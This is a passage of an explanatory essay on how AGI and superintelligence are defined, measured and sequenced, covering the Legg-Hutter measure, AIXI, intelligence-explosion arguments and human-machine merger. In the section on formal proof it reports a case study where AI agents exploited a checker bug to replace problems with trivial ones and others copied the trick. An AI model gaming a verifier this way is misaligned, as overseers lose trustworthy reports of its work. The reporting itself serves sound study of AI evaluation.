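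Microsoft adopted an existing narrow use of the term. Vallotton (2025), in *Superintelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence ministry, notes that people sometimes call a system superintelligent if it far surpasses humans in a single domain, although the report itself reserves ASI for systems that do so in all domains. Suleyman's safety reason for staying narrow is that he thinks domain-specific systems are easier to contain. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A company that follows this plan has decided not to build ASI in the academic sense, even if it calls the result superintelligence.

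### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention humans. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

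- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a month of running a bakery.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
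- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an exploring agent earns 0.2 in each of the first 80 rounds and 1.0 in every round after that. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick one time horizon for every task, so they capped the total reward available in each environment. The way an environment spreads that reward over time determines how much early success counts.

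The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, an average cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter gave the simpler ones more weight.

A simplified example shows how the sum works. Suppose only two environments exist, both versions of a game from Legg and Hutter in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Each version has 100 rounds and a reward of 0.01 for each correct guess. In the fair version the coins are ordinary, and in the rigged version the number of heads repeats the sequence 0, 1, 2. Suppose also that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the fair version and 5 bits long for the rigged one (real programs would be much longer), which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

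One agent always guesses one head. The other looks for patterns, so it soon spots the rigged cycle, but it also sees a few patterns in the fair game that aren't there.

| Agent | Reward in fair game | Reward in rigged game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50/8 + 0.33/32 = 0.073 |
| Looks for patterns | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.48/8 + 0.95/32 = 0.090 |

The pattern-seeker scores higher, but its lead depends on program length, which varies with the reference machine, the simple universal computer that runs the program. A machine with a built-in instruction for cycles needs very few bits for the rigged game, and another machine may need more. If the program took 10 bits instead of 5, the weight of the rigged game would fall to 1/1,024. The agent that always guesses one head would then score about 0.0628 and the pattern-seeker about 0.0609, so their order would reverse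 although neither agent had changed.

Theorists often treat the choice of universal machine as a minor problem. Any universal machine can run a translator for programs written for another, so the two program lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. Genewein and colleagues accept this but add that the choice may matter in practice. The effect can be large, since a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested a rule such as using the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would stop people from picking a machine to suit a favourite agent, but there is no obvious reason why the smallest machine should give the most sensible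 weights.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, even after choosing a machine. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore generally cannot be sure that it is the shortest. For this reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

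A simple environment can still be difficult. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but Go is very hard to play well. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurring criticism that the measure weights environments by description length when it should weight them by difficulty, and that it gives the simplest problems very high weight. This is awkward for a measure of superintelligence, because a superintelligent system's advantage may lie in complicated problems that each add almost nothing to the score.

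AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, also known as Universal AI, gets the highest possible score. It first treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward across all the possibilities. A specialised chess program might well beat AIXI at chess, but no agent has a higher weighted average, as long as AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

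AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could build it. Genewein and colleagues place it at the top of a continuous scale, with human-level AGI much lower down and ASI somewhere in between. They use the Legg-Hutter score as a guide to what "more intelligent" could mean and do not try to measure anything with it. Two systems with similar scores can have very different strengths, so even an exact score could not show whether a system was superhuman at virtually everything.

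### Physical and logical limits

Any real ASI would fall short of AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues list further reasons why it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between computers on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least about a fifteenth of a second along the surface. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. These limits still allow machines far more capable than present ones.

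Time and materials are likely to limit an ASI sooner. An ASI could propose a new medicine in seconds, but it would have to wait for a trial unless it could simulate the human body precisely enough. Building a factory takes time, energy and raw materials, and some arrangements of matter that are logically possible may be physically impossible to make. An ASI would also have incomplete information and imprecise instruments, which limit how well anyone can predict or control complex systems such as the weather or an economy.

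Other limits come from mathematics. Turing showed that no program can always determine whether other programs will stop, so even an ASI could not write one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Some problems can be solved in principle but take too many steps. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching an impossibly large tree of moves.

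Chess also shows why such limits predict so little about what an ASI could do. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because good approximations take much less computation than exact solutions. To prove that an ASI could not do something useful, one would have to show that even a good approximation was infeasible, and Genewein and colleagues say that theory is much less helpful on that question. The known limits don't settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

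### Measuring above the human ceiling

An ordinary test stops being informative when systems get close to full marks. If two systems both score 100%, the test can't show which is better, and near the top a few mistakes in the answer key can matter more than differences in ability. Testers can write harder questions, but only while somebody knows the answers. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition in *From AGI to ASI* doesn't provide a practical test either, because a huge group of experts would need many years to supply the comparison.

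Relative ratings don't require an answer key. In chess, programs play one another and the Elo system turns their results into ratings, so nobody has to know the best moves. A player rated *d* points above another has an expected share of the game points of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 91% for a 400-point lead. If one program takes 91% of the game points against the human champion, and a newer one takes 91% against that program, the newer one rates about 800 points above the champion.

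Ratings are limited because they only compare players in the same pool. If every program misunderstands the same kind of position, the ratings won't reveal it, and if the top programs always draw, the ratings can't separate them. A chess rating also doesn't measure skill at contract law. For essays or business plans, someone has to pick the winner, and human judges may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from one that only sounds brilliant. Genewein and colleagues list competitive games as a candidate method, but think nobody has yet solved the problem of turning them into a practical test of general superhuman ability.

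Formal proof provides a more certain test. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language that a computer can check line by line, and the checker accepts or rejects it regardless of how it was found. In one case reported by Outlook India, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result, which also has a formally verifiable proof.

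This method works only where people can state the goal exactly, which covers mathematics and some software but not most of what governments and businesses do. The formal statement can also differ from what people meant to prove, and the checker can have bugs. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though several agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. Even a sound proof shows only that the theorem is true, not whether the system had a deep insight or tried a vast number of ideas, or how it would do at anything else.

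Testers can sometimes create questions whose answers only they know. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. SuperARC, a test that Genewein and colleagues cite, generates puzzles at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, so its designers can keep raising the difficulty without asking people for solutions. But skill at artificial puzzles may not carry over to other work.

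A past discovery can also serve as a test, because the answer is already known. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. The tester would have to keep every later idea out of the training data, which would be difficult. Passing would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would not show that the system met either definition of ASI. General relativity was largely one man's work, so passing would show only that the system had matched the best individual in one field.

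Judging AI by its real-world results can cover a wider range of work. If an AI designs a battery to last twice as long, people can test whether it does without understanding the design. Genewein and colleagues suggest scientific progress, economic productivity and efficient use of resources as possible measures. Such results arrive slowly, and their causes are hard to identify. If a bakery chain's profits rise after an AI takes over its management, the AI may be brilliant, or a competitor may have closed. Controlled trials can separate these causes, but by the time a five-year trial ends, developers may have long since replaced the system being tested.

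## Judging whether AGI or superintelligence comes first

In the usual story, people build human-level AI, which then builds something better. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes this as one way superintelligence might come about. Other writers expect superintelligence to come first. Much of the disagreement comes from using "first" and "superintelligence" to mean different things, but the two sides also disagree about how broad an AI's abilities must be for it to do AI research.

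### Abilities, strategies and effects on society

AGI-first and ASI-first are usually claims about the order in which AI systems gain abilities. People can also use these labels to describe a developer's strategy, or what it plans to build and release.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the best-known ASI-first strategy. On its website, SSI calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Having no other products is supposed to protect its research from short-term commercial pressure, but it also means the company needs patient investors. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion.

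Sutskever sounds less committed to the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still intended a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He liked staying out of a market that forces companies into difficult trade-offs, but superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to think that people can only grasp what powerful AI is like by seeing it at work. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first.

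In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) announced Nvidia's investment and still called SSI a straight-shot lab. Soon afterwards, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that the company would launch its first language model within days. If SSI sells a model that is not superintelligent, its strategy will look more like its competitors'.

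A company's strategy doesn't determine the order in which abilities appear. SSI could build a human-level system in its laboratory but release nothing until it reached superintelligence. The public would then see superintelligence first, even though AGI had come earlier. A company trying to build AGI could also overshoot and build superintelligence first.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks whether AGI will come before or after the other large changes that AI could bring to society. It sketches three possible paths:

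- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts rapid self-improvement. Superintelligent agents then appear in a world much like today's.
- **Turbocharged economy.** AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage agents at roughly human level, and an intelligence explosion comes later.
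- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. More independent systems are later built into the same infrastructure.

The path affects what is worth preparing for. Forethought thinks preparing to automate safety research is especially important if the explosion will be silent. On the economic path, different groups may hold power by the time anyone can build AGI, and legal frameworks for AI agents become more valuable. On the third path, decision-makers might understand their situation far better than they can today, or their AI assistants might mislead them.

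Forethought doubts that people should plan mainly for the silent path, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current AI already seems close to the kinds of system that could cause important changes. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but there could be exceptions, and Forethought is more confident that the order of AGI and superintelligence matters than about which will come first.

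On the economic path, the two questions can have different answers. Growth speeds up before AGI, so AGI is not the first transformative AI. But people have roughly human-level agents to work with before the intelligence explosion, so AGI could still come before ASI.

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, uses "AGI-first" in another sense, to mean that AGI becomes dominant before decentralised collective intelligence, in which many participants solve problems together without central control. Williams argues that whichever form becomes dominant first will become locked in, with AGI leading to concentrated power and the decentralised form to cooperation.

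The argument relies heavily on analogies with other systems in which early choices were hard to reverse, and Williams proposes testing it with simulations and historical case studies. It also assumes that companies, armies or governments would control AGI, which might not be true if someone published a capable model that anyone could run. Even if the argument is correct, it concerns how intelligence is organised, and a decentralised network could be below, at or above human level.

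### When every ASI is also an AGI

The order of abilities follows partly from the definitions. Suppose a system is an AGI if it at least matches the median human on a share *g* of a fixed list of cognitive tasks, and an ASI if it beats the best human on a share *a* of them.

1. A system that beats the best human at a task also does at least as well as the median human at that task.
2. So an ASI at least matches the median human on a share *a* of the tasks.
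3. If *g* is no larger than *a*, this is enough to make it an AGI.

For example, if AGI requires 51% of the tasks and ASI requires 95%, every ASI is an AGI. The first ASI must then either appear after the first AGI or be the first AGI itself, crossing both thresholds at once. Genewein and colleagues likewise define an ASI as a kind of artificial general intelligence.

The argument fails if AGI requires competence at a larger share of tasks than superintelligence does. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes how often people use the two terms interchangeably and offers clearer definitions. By its definitions, AGI can do *any* cognitive task that a human can, while superintelligence far exceeds the best human brains in *virtually all* domains. A system could therefore be a superintelligence without being an AGI if it outclassed every scientist, lawyer and novelist but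 couldn't follow a conversation in a noisy room.

ASI can also come before AGI simply because the definition of AGI includes a condition that the definition of ASI lacks. Aguirre's full AGI must act autonomously, so a superhuman system that only answers questions could come before it. HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, so a superhuman system that costs $10 million a day to run could come before HLMI.

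A less obvious mismatch is that a system could fit Sutskever's own idea of superintelligence before it counts as an AGI. He told Patel to imagine a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted this with the charter's AGI, which he described as already able to do every job. The 15-year-old would fail a medical exam at first, and might not count as an AGI until it had learned enough jobs. The mismatch disappears if the test for AGI lets the AI train before each task, as human doctors do. A system that learns everything better than the best human learner would then also pass as an AGI.

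How quickly an ability goes from ordinary to superhuman also matters. Suppose that general intelligence consists of ten abilities, and that AI reaches the median human level in one more of them each year, starting in year 1. ASI requires AI to surpass the best human in nine of the ten. The table shows when AI reaches each threshold if an ability takes either three years or six months to go from the median human level to beyond the best human.

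| Time from median to beyond the best | AGI, if six abilities are enough | AGI, if all ten are necessary | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
| Six months | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 9.5 |

ASI comes first only in the second row, and only if AGI requires all ten abilities. By year 9.5 the system is better than anyone at nine of them, but it doesn't reach the median in the tenth until year 10. With the looser definition of AGI, ASI comes later at either speed.

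The model assumes that abilities improve separately. If many of them depend on a single missing ingredient, a system could cross both thresholds at once. For example, an AI might beat the best humans on 45 tasks out of 100 and fail the other 55 because they all require it to remember last week's work. It wouldn't yet be an AGI, even if that required only a simple majority of the tasks. If engineers gave it an excellent memory, it might beat the best humans on 96 tasks and become an AGI and an ASI on the same day. A mediocre memory might bring it only to the human median on the 55 tasks, which would make it an AGI but not yet an ASI.

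A purely human-level system is unlikely, for the reasons Gubrud gave. Genewein and colleagues add that digital systems can read several books in seconds. An AI with median judgement could therefore be superhuman wherever speed or numbers matter, though it would not necessarily have better ideas.

### Why technical fields could become superhuman first

If "superintelligence" can mean domain superintelligence, it has already come first. Chess programs surpassed every human player long before anyone could plausibly claim to have built AGI, and AlphaGo later did the same at Go. But people who predict ASI before AGI usually mean superhuman ability in a domain broader than a board game.

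*Will we reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) before artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an essay from the company Trexo Robotics, predicts that AI will solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, science and programming while general agents that can fully replace workers are still years away. One of its examples is AlphaTensor, an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The essay attributes the delay in general agents to limited training data and computing power. A system that was superhuman across all these subjects would be much broader than AlphaGo, but it might still be unable to do ordinary work such as running a bakery.

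A good reason to expect AI to improve quickly in these subjects is that computers can mark much of the work. A developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, run a checker on each attempt, and adjust the model to make successful approaches more likely. A checker that takes one second per proof can mark 86,400 proofs a day. By contrast, a bakery that judges its manager by monthly profits gets twelve results a year, all affected by the weather and the competition.

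This reason applies to some kinds of technical work much more than others. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting. Programmers can test whether software runs, though they may disagree about whether customers will like it. In drug discovery, which the Trexo essay also predicts AI will transform, the decisive check is often a trial in patients. AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because laboratories had spent decades measuring them, but many scientific problems have no such collection of answers.

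It is also unclear how far skill in subjects with checkable answers carries over to other subjects. A model that learns to plan a long proof might get better at planning a product launch, in which case training on mathematics would also bring AGI closer. If the skill doesn't transfer, the gap between technical and everyday abilities will widen.

### Whether a specialised AI researcher could build ASI

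A more ambitious argument for ASI-first goes like this:

1. Specialised AI can far surpass people without having general ability. AlphaGo did this at Go, with less computing power than current language models use.
2. AI research is also a specialised job.
3. So developers could build an AI that far surpasses people at AI research and can do little else.
4. It would design better AIs, which would design better ones again, until one of them was an ASI.

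AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that the feedback loop of AI improving AI may start well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general, which is also the idea behind "seed AI".

Even if all four steps are right, the resulting ASI would still be an AGI under matching definitions. The argument would show that nobody needs an AGI to build an ASI, but not that ASI can exist before AGI. One of the intermediate designs might be a human-level AGI, or the research AI might go straight from narrow systems to a superhuman general one.

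The second step is the most doubtful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a full cycle of AI development, in which a system would have to formulate research questions, design and run experiments, and test and refine the new AI. Current systems help by writing code, analysing papers and generating training data, but they struggle with longer or less well-defined tasks.

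Go is a much easier subject for a specialised AI than AI research. Its rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. An AI researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking, and a single experiment can occupy a large computer for weeks. There is also no agreed score for general intelligence that could serve as the AI's goal, as winning does in Go. If the research AI maximised a benchmark, it might produce systems good at the benchmark and poor at everything else.

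Defenders of the argument can answer that a designer doesn't need the skills of the thing it designs. None of AlphaGo's creators could have beaten it at Go. A research AI could likewise invent a better way for machines to learn without knowing any contract law, and the resulting system could learn contract law from books and from lawyers' corrections. So the research AI needs only the skills that AI research requires, which are narrower than the whole range of human work.

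AI research still requires a fairly broad set of skills, including reading, writing, mathematics, programming, planning, and remembering what last month's experiments showed. It doesn't require good hearing, and it may not require much skill at comforting customers. An AI could therefore automate AI research completely and still score below 100% on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues. The same AI might already count as AGI under a definition that requires only median performance on most cognitive tasks.

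*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also predicts that the automation of AI research will accelerate progress just as AI surpasses top humans in broad areas of science and engineering. The paper notes that its results depend heavily on guesswork. If its timing is right, the AI that starts this acceleration will have broad abilities, unlike AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

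People and narrower systems can also share the work of improving AI. AlphaTensor is a small example. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices without any wider knowledge of AI. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, so this improved a component of AI.

A partnership between people and AI can speed up research only so far. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their present speed, research would go at most five times as fast. At 95%, the limit would be twenty times. Research can go faster than that only if the AI takes over the remaining work, which is probably the hardest part to specify, or people find a way to do without that work.

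A specialised research AI could bring ASI closer, and might help people build it before any system qualified as AGI. But AlphaGo is weak evidence that a truly narrow system could build ASI on its own. The systems that Forethought describes help with research by working with code, papers and training data, which takes much wider abilities than playing Go.

### What recent results suggest

The strongest recent results come mostly from mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2025 and 2026, some of which required a lot of computation. The best evidence of weakness in the same period concerns memory and learning.

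| Area | Result | Year | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Faster matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits | 2025 | Measurable gains in efficiency |
| Mathematics | A proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups | 2026 | A formal proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs |
| Mathematics | Possible refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long certain logic problems take to solve | 2026 | Candidates only |
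| Programming | Translation of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks | 2026 | A working codebase that people can run and test |
| Security | Nearly a thousand ways for a user to gain forbidden privileges in the core of Linux, with draft repairs | 2026 | The AI validated the flaws itself |
| Storing new memories | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 | 2025 | The ten-domain test |
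| Learning after training | Conversations and documents leave a model's underlying knowledge unchanged | 2026 | A description in the press, without a score |

The results in mathematics and programming are selected successes, so they show what AI has managed at least once but not how often it fails at similar problems. Most of them also lack a direct comparison with people. A team of engineers might need far longer than two weeks to translate 500,000 lines of code, but nobody appears to have tested this.

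Combining results from different systems is also risky. The AI that works on a conjecture in 2026 is not the GPT-5 of 2025, and newer models may do better on the memory test. GPT-5's scores on the ten-domain test avoid this problem because they all come from one system. They are evidence of uneven abilities, but not of superhuman mathematics, since full marks require only the ability of a well-educated adult.

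There is less evidence on learning, but it is more recent. Globes describes fixed knowledge as a limitation of even the smartest language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can partly work around this by giving the model notes to read each time, which may be enough for a short job.

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could be seen as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), because they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but so unreliable elsewhere that it often took human expertise to know where to trust them. If that counts as AGI, AGI has clearly arrived before ASI, since o3 did not beat the best humans at nearly everything. The prediction that AGI will come first is therefore safer under less demanding definitions of AGI.

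With stricter definitions, the order depends on which pair one compares.

| AGI means | Superintelligence means | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Beating every human in one field, such as Go | Superintelligence, which already exists in this sense |
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Beating the best humans throughout mathematics, science and programming | Uncertain, because it depends on how many everyday tasks require learning on the job |
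| Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Beating the best human at nearly every task | AGI, or both together |
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Beating large groups of experts at virtually every task | AGI, or both together, though the higher bar makes a tie less likely |
| The level of a well-educated adult in every domain | Beating the best human in nearly every domain | Either |

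The third and fourth rows follow from the definitions, so no test result could overturn them. Test results can help show whether AI will cross the two thresholds together. The current pattern makes a joint crossing more plausible than it would be if all abilities improved at the same rate, because much of what AI still lacks for AGI may be in a few weak areas.

In the last row, superintelligence could come first because of memory. An AI that surpassed the best humans in nine of the ten domains but could not store new memories would be superhuman in nearly every domain without qualifying as an AGI. This is unlikely if memory is important for the other nine. A scientist who forgot every experiment overnight would struggle to outdo the best scientists alive, however good she was at mathematics.

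SSI may be working on this weakness. Unnamed experts cited by Globes say its model can update its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while it reads a document. The report mixes an investor's remarks with rumour, so it is poor evidence that the method works. If a developer solves the problem, the useful test will be to give the new system a wide range of jobs that earlier models failed and see how many improve. A large improvement in nearly all of them would suggest that one missing ability had been limiting AI, and would make it more likely that AGI and ASI arrive together. If only a few improve, other weaknesses remain, and AI is more likely to reach AGI while still well short of superintelligence.

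## Working out what a convergence stage would be

Convergence has no established definition as a stage after AGI and ASI, and people who write about what might follow superintelligence usually use other terms. *Beyond Superintelligence* (Shimel, 2026), a report from the technology publisher Techstrong, describes six possible destinations, none of which it calls convergence: a runaway intelligence explosion, a slower and messier version of it, a collective of many specialised AI agents, a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines working together, intelligence sold as a utility like electricity, and no endpoint.

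The closest match is "constraint, cultivation, and convergence" in Lifeboat Foundation's *How Close Are We to Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the book *Superalignment*. These are three phases of a strategy for keeping AI safe, and each corresponds to a level of what the post calls "intelligence maturity". In the last phase, human and artificial minds converge, but the post does not place this phase after ASI.

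Other writers use "convergence" for things that would come earlier. In *The Great Convergence*, Bouzid (2025) uses it for a fusion of biology and technology that he thinks is already under way. CYD Campus' *What is Superintelligence?*, a Swiss government report, uses it for a combination of machine-learning techniques that might lead to ASI.

A convergence stage could mean at least three things. Specialised and general AI could meet in a single system, people could merge with machines, or separate AI systems could approach the same limit of ability. Many people have predicted a merger of people and machines, though they rarely call it convergence. The other two meanings are attempts to reconstruct what the term might mean, and nobody seems to have proposed either as a stage. To count as a stage after ASI, convergence would have to involve something that ASI doesn't already include, and people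 would have to be able to recognise it when it arrived.

### Specialised and general AI meeting in one system

Suppose that human mental work consists of 100 tasks, and that an ASI must beat the best humans at 95 of them. One system beats everyone at 30 technical tasks and fails the other 70. Another does all 100 about as well as a median person. If each becomes superhuman at ten more tasks a year, the first qualifies as an ASI after six and a half years and the second after nine and a half.

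Both systems are then general and superhuman, which is what ASI usually means. The Swiss report puts ASI at the far end of AI development. So the two routes meet at ASI and not at a stage beyond it. In this example, a different company builds a second ASI three years after the first. The second ASI could matter a great deal for competition and safety, but it doesn't represent a higher level of ability. The two systems may never be equal either, because the first will probably have improved further by then.

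This reading adds a new stage only if "ASI" means domain superintelligence, as in Suleyman's "medical superintelligence". The stages would then be AGI, a superhuman specialist, and a system that is both general and superhuman. Whether the third stage is distinct depends on how many fields the system must excel in. If one is enough, the first AGI would probably qualify, since Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many tasks. Even a mediocre assistant with a built-in chess program would qualify. If the system must excel in nearly every field, convergence is another name for what most authors call ASI. A general system that outdid every scientist but not every novelist would be at a real level in between, but that level would come before ASI in this usual sense.

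Convergence in this sense would arrive when one system had passed a test for AGI and also beaten the best humans in nearly every field. It can't be a stage after ASI, because the same results would establish both convergence and ASI.

### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which "the universe wakes up". These are stages in the evolution of information, so AGI and ASI are not among them. Kurzweil told Big Think that people are now late in the fourth epoch. The merger in the fifth needs AI that is "equal to us" and the nanotechnology to put it inside bodies and brains, so on this account it requires AGI but not ASI.

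In Kurzweil's later timetable, ASI comes before people connect their brains to AI. According to the jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Nanotechnology would extend the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. ZME Science reports that the interfaces may use tiny robots that enter the brain's capillaries without surgery. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Kurzweil predicts that people will build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI".

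In this version, ASI comes first because it helps engineers build the connection. This practical reason could turn out to be wrong, since human neuroscientists might design a good enough interface on their own or with weaker AI. Kurzweil himself gave an earlier date in 2019, when, according to the technology conference COSM, he expected people to link the top layer of the brain to the cloud during the 2030s.

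Kurzweil calls the merger the Singularity, whereas Vinge used that name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil also expects people to improve their own minds fast enough to adapt. He applies the word "convergent" to the trends in computing, biology and small-scale engineering that he thinks will lead to the merger, not to the merger itself.

Those trends are better evidence that AI will become powerful than that people will merge with it. Kurzweil calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005. Cheap computing helps developers train AI, but connecting a large part of a living brain to a computer also requires safe devices, clinical trials and an understanding of what the brain's signals mean.

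### Merging gradually

Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, described something much less dramatic. He thought that the merge had already started and that people were a few years into it, because phones told them when to do things, social media feeds determined how they felt and search engines decided what they thought. It could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. The alternative he feared was that humans would serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

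Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. But joining a team doesn't guarantee peace, since humans already belong to one species and still fight wars. Hudson (2017) pointed out in a reply that the plan also assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

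The argument also makes it hard to place the merger after ASI, because a merger meant to prevent a conflict with superhuman AI has to happen before the AI could win one. The same problem applies to the scheme described in a Lifeboat Foundation post, which treats control of AI as indispensable now but only as an early scaffold, to be followed by the ethical and emotional development of AI and later by merging. If control stopped working when ASI arrived and the merger came years later, people would have to rely entirely on that development in the meantime.

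Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, took up Altman's idea in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He expects people to connect with AI in a wide range of ways, some closer than others, rather than merge with it at a single moment. Many people might use only external devices. Headbands that read the brain's electrical signals already monitor tiredness in heavy machinery operators, and researchers at Meta have used AI and magnetic brain readings to guess which objects people were picturing. Other devices stimulate the brain as well as read it, and Ball imagines one that makes people aware of connections between their own ideas. He also thinks a better user interface might be enough, since writing changed how people think without any implant.

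Altman has since moved towards the more literal version. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* describes his brain–computer interface start-up, which reached a valuation of $850 million before it had fully launched. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the devices will work.

### What a person would add to a superintelligence

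An ASI might gain very little from a human partner. Suppose an AI gets 99 of every 100 yes-or-no business decisions right, a bakery owner joined to it gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 11% of decisions, and the AI will be right in eleven of every twelve disagreements. If the owner can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she should always defer to the AI, and the pair will get 99 of 100 right, the same as the AI alone. She would also slow it down. If the AI can make 1,000 decisions an hour and she can consider ten, waiting for her approval each time would cut their output by 99%.

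A person connected to an AI could improve the results if she knew something the AI didn't. Hyperdimensional gives the example of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully put into words. A baker may feel when dough is ready but be unable to explain how she knows. An AI with access to her brain signals might learn to use that knowledge. This is a good reason to connect people to AI that isn't yet superhuman, but a weaker reason to connect them to an ASI, which could observe thousands of bakers and measure the dough itself. The AI would also no longer need the baker after it had learned the skill.

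amelia (2025), in *Closer to One*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an ASI would want people's memories. It would be in the ASI's interest to help people digitise their minds and merge with it, because it could then understand them from the inside and would not have to rely on what they chose to disclose. This is a better answer than it may first appear, since being superhuman at every task would not tell an ASI what a particular woman remembers about her grandmother. But reading someone's memories is not the same as merging with her. If the ASI wanted only the information, it could copy her memories and leave her as she was, or do something worse.

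### Merging to keep human agency

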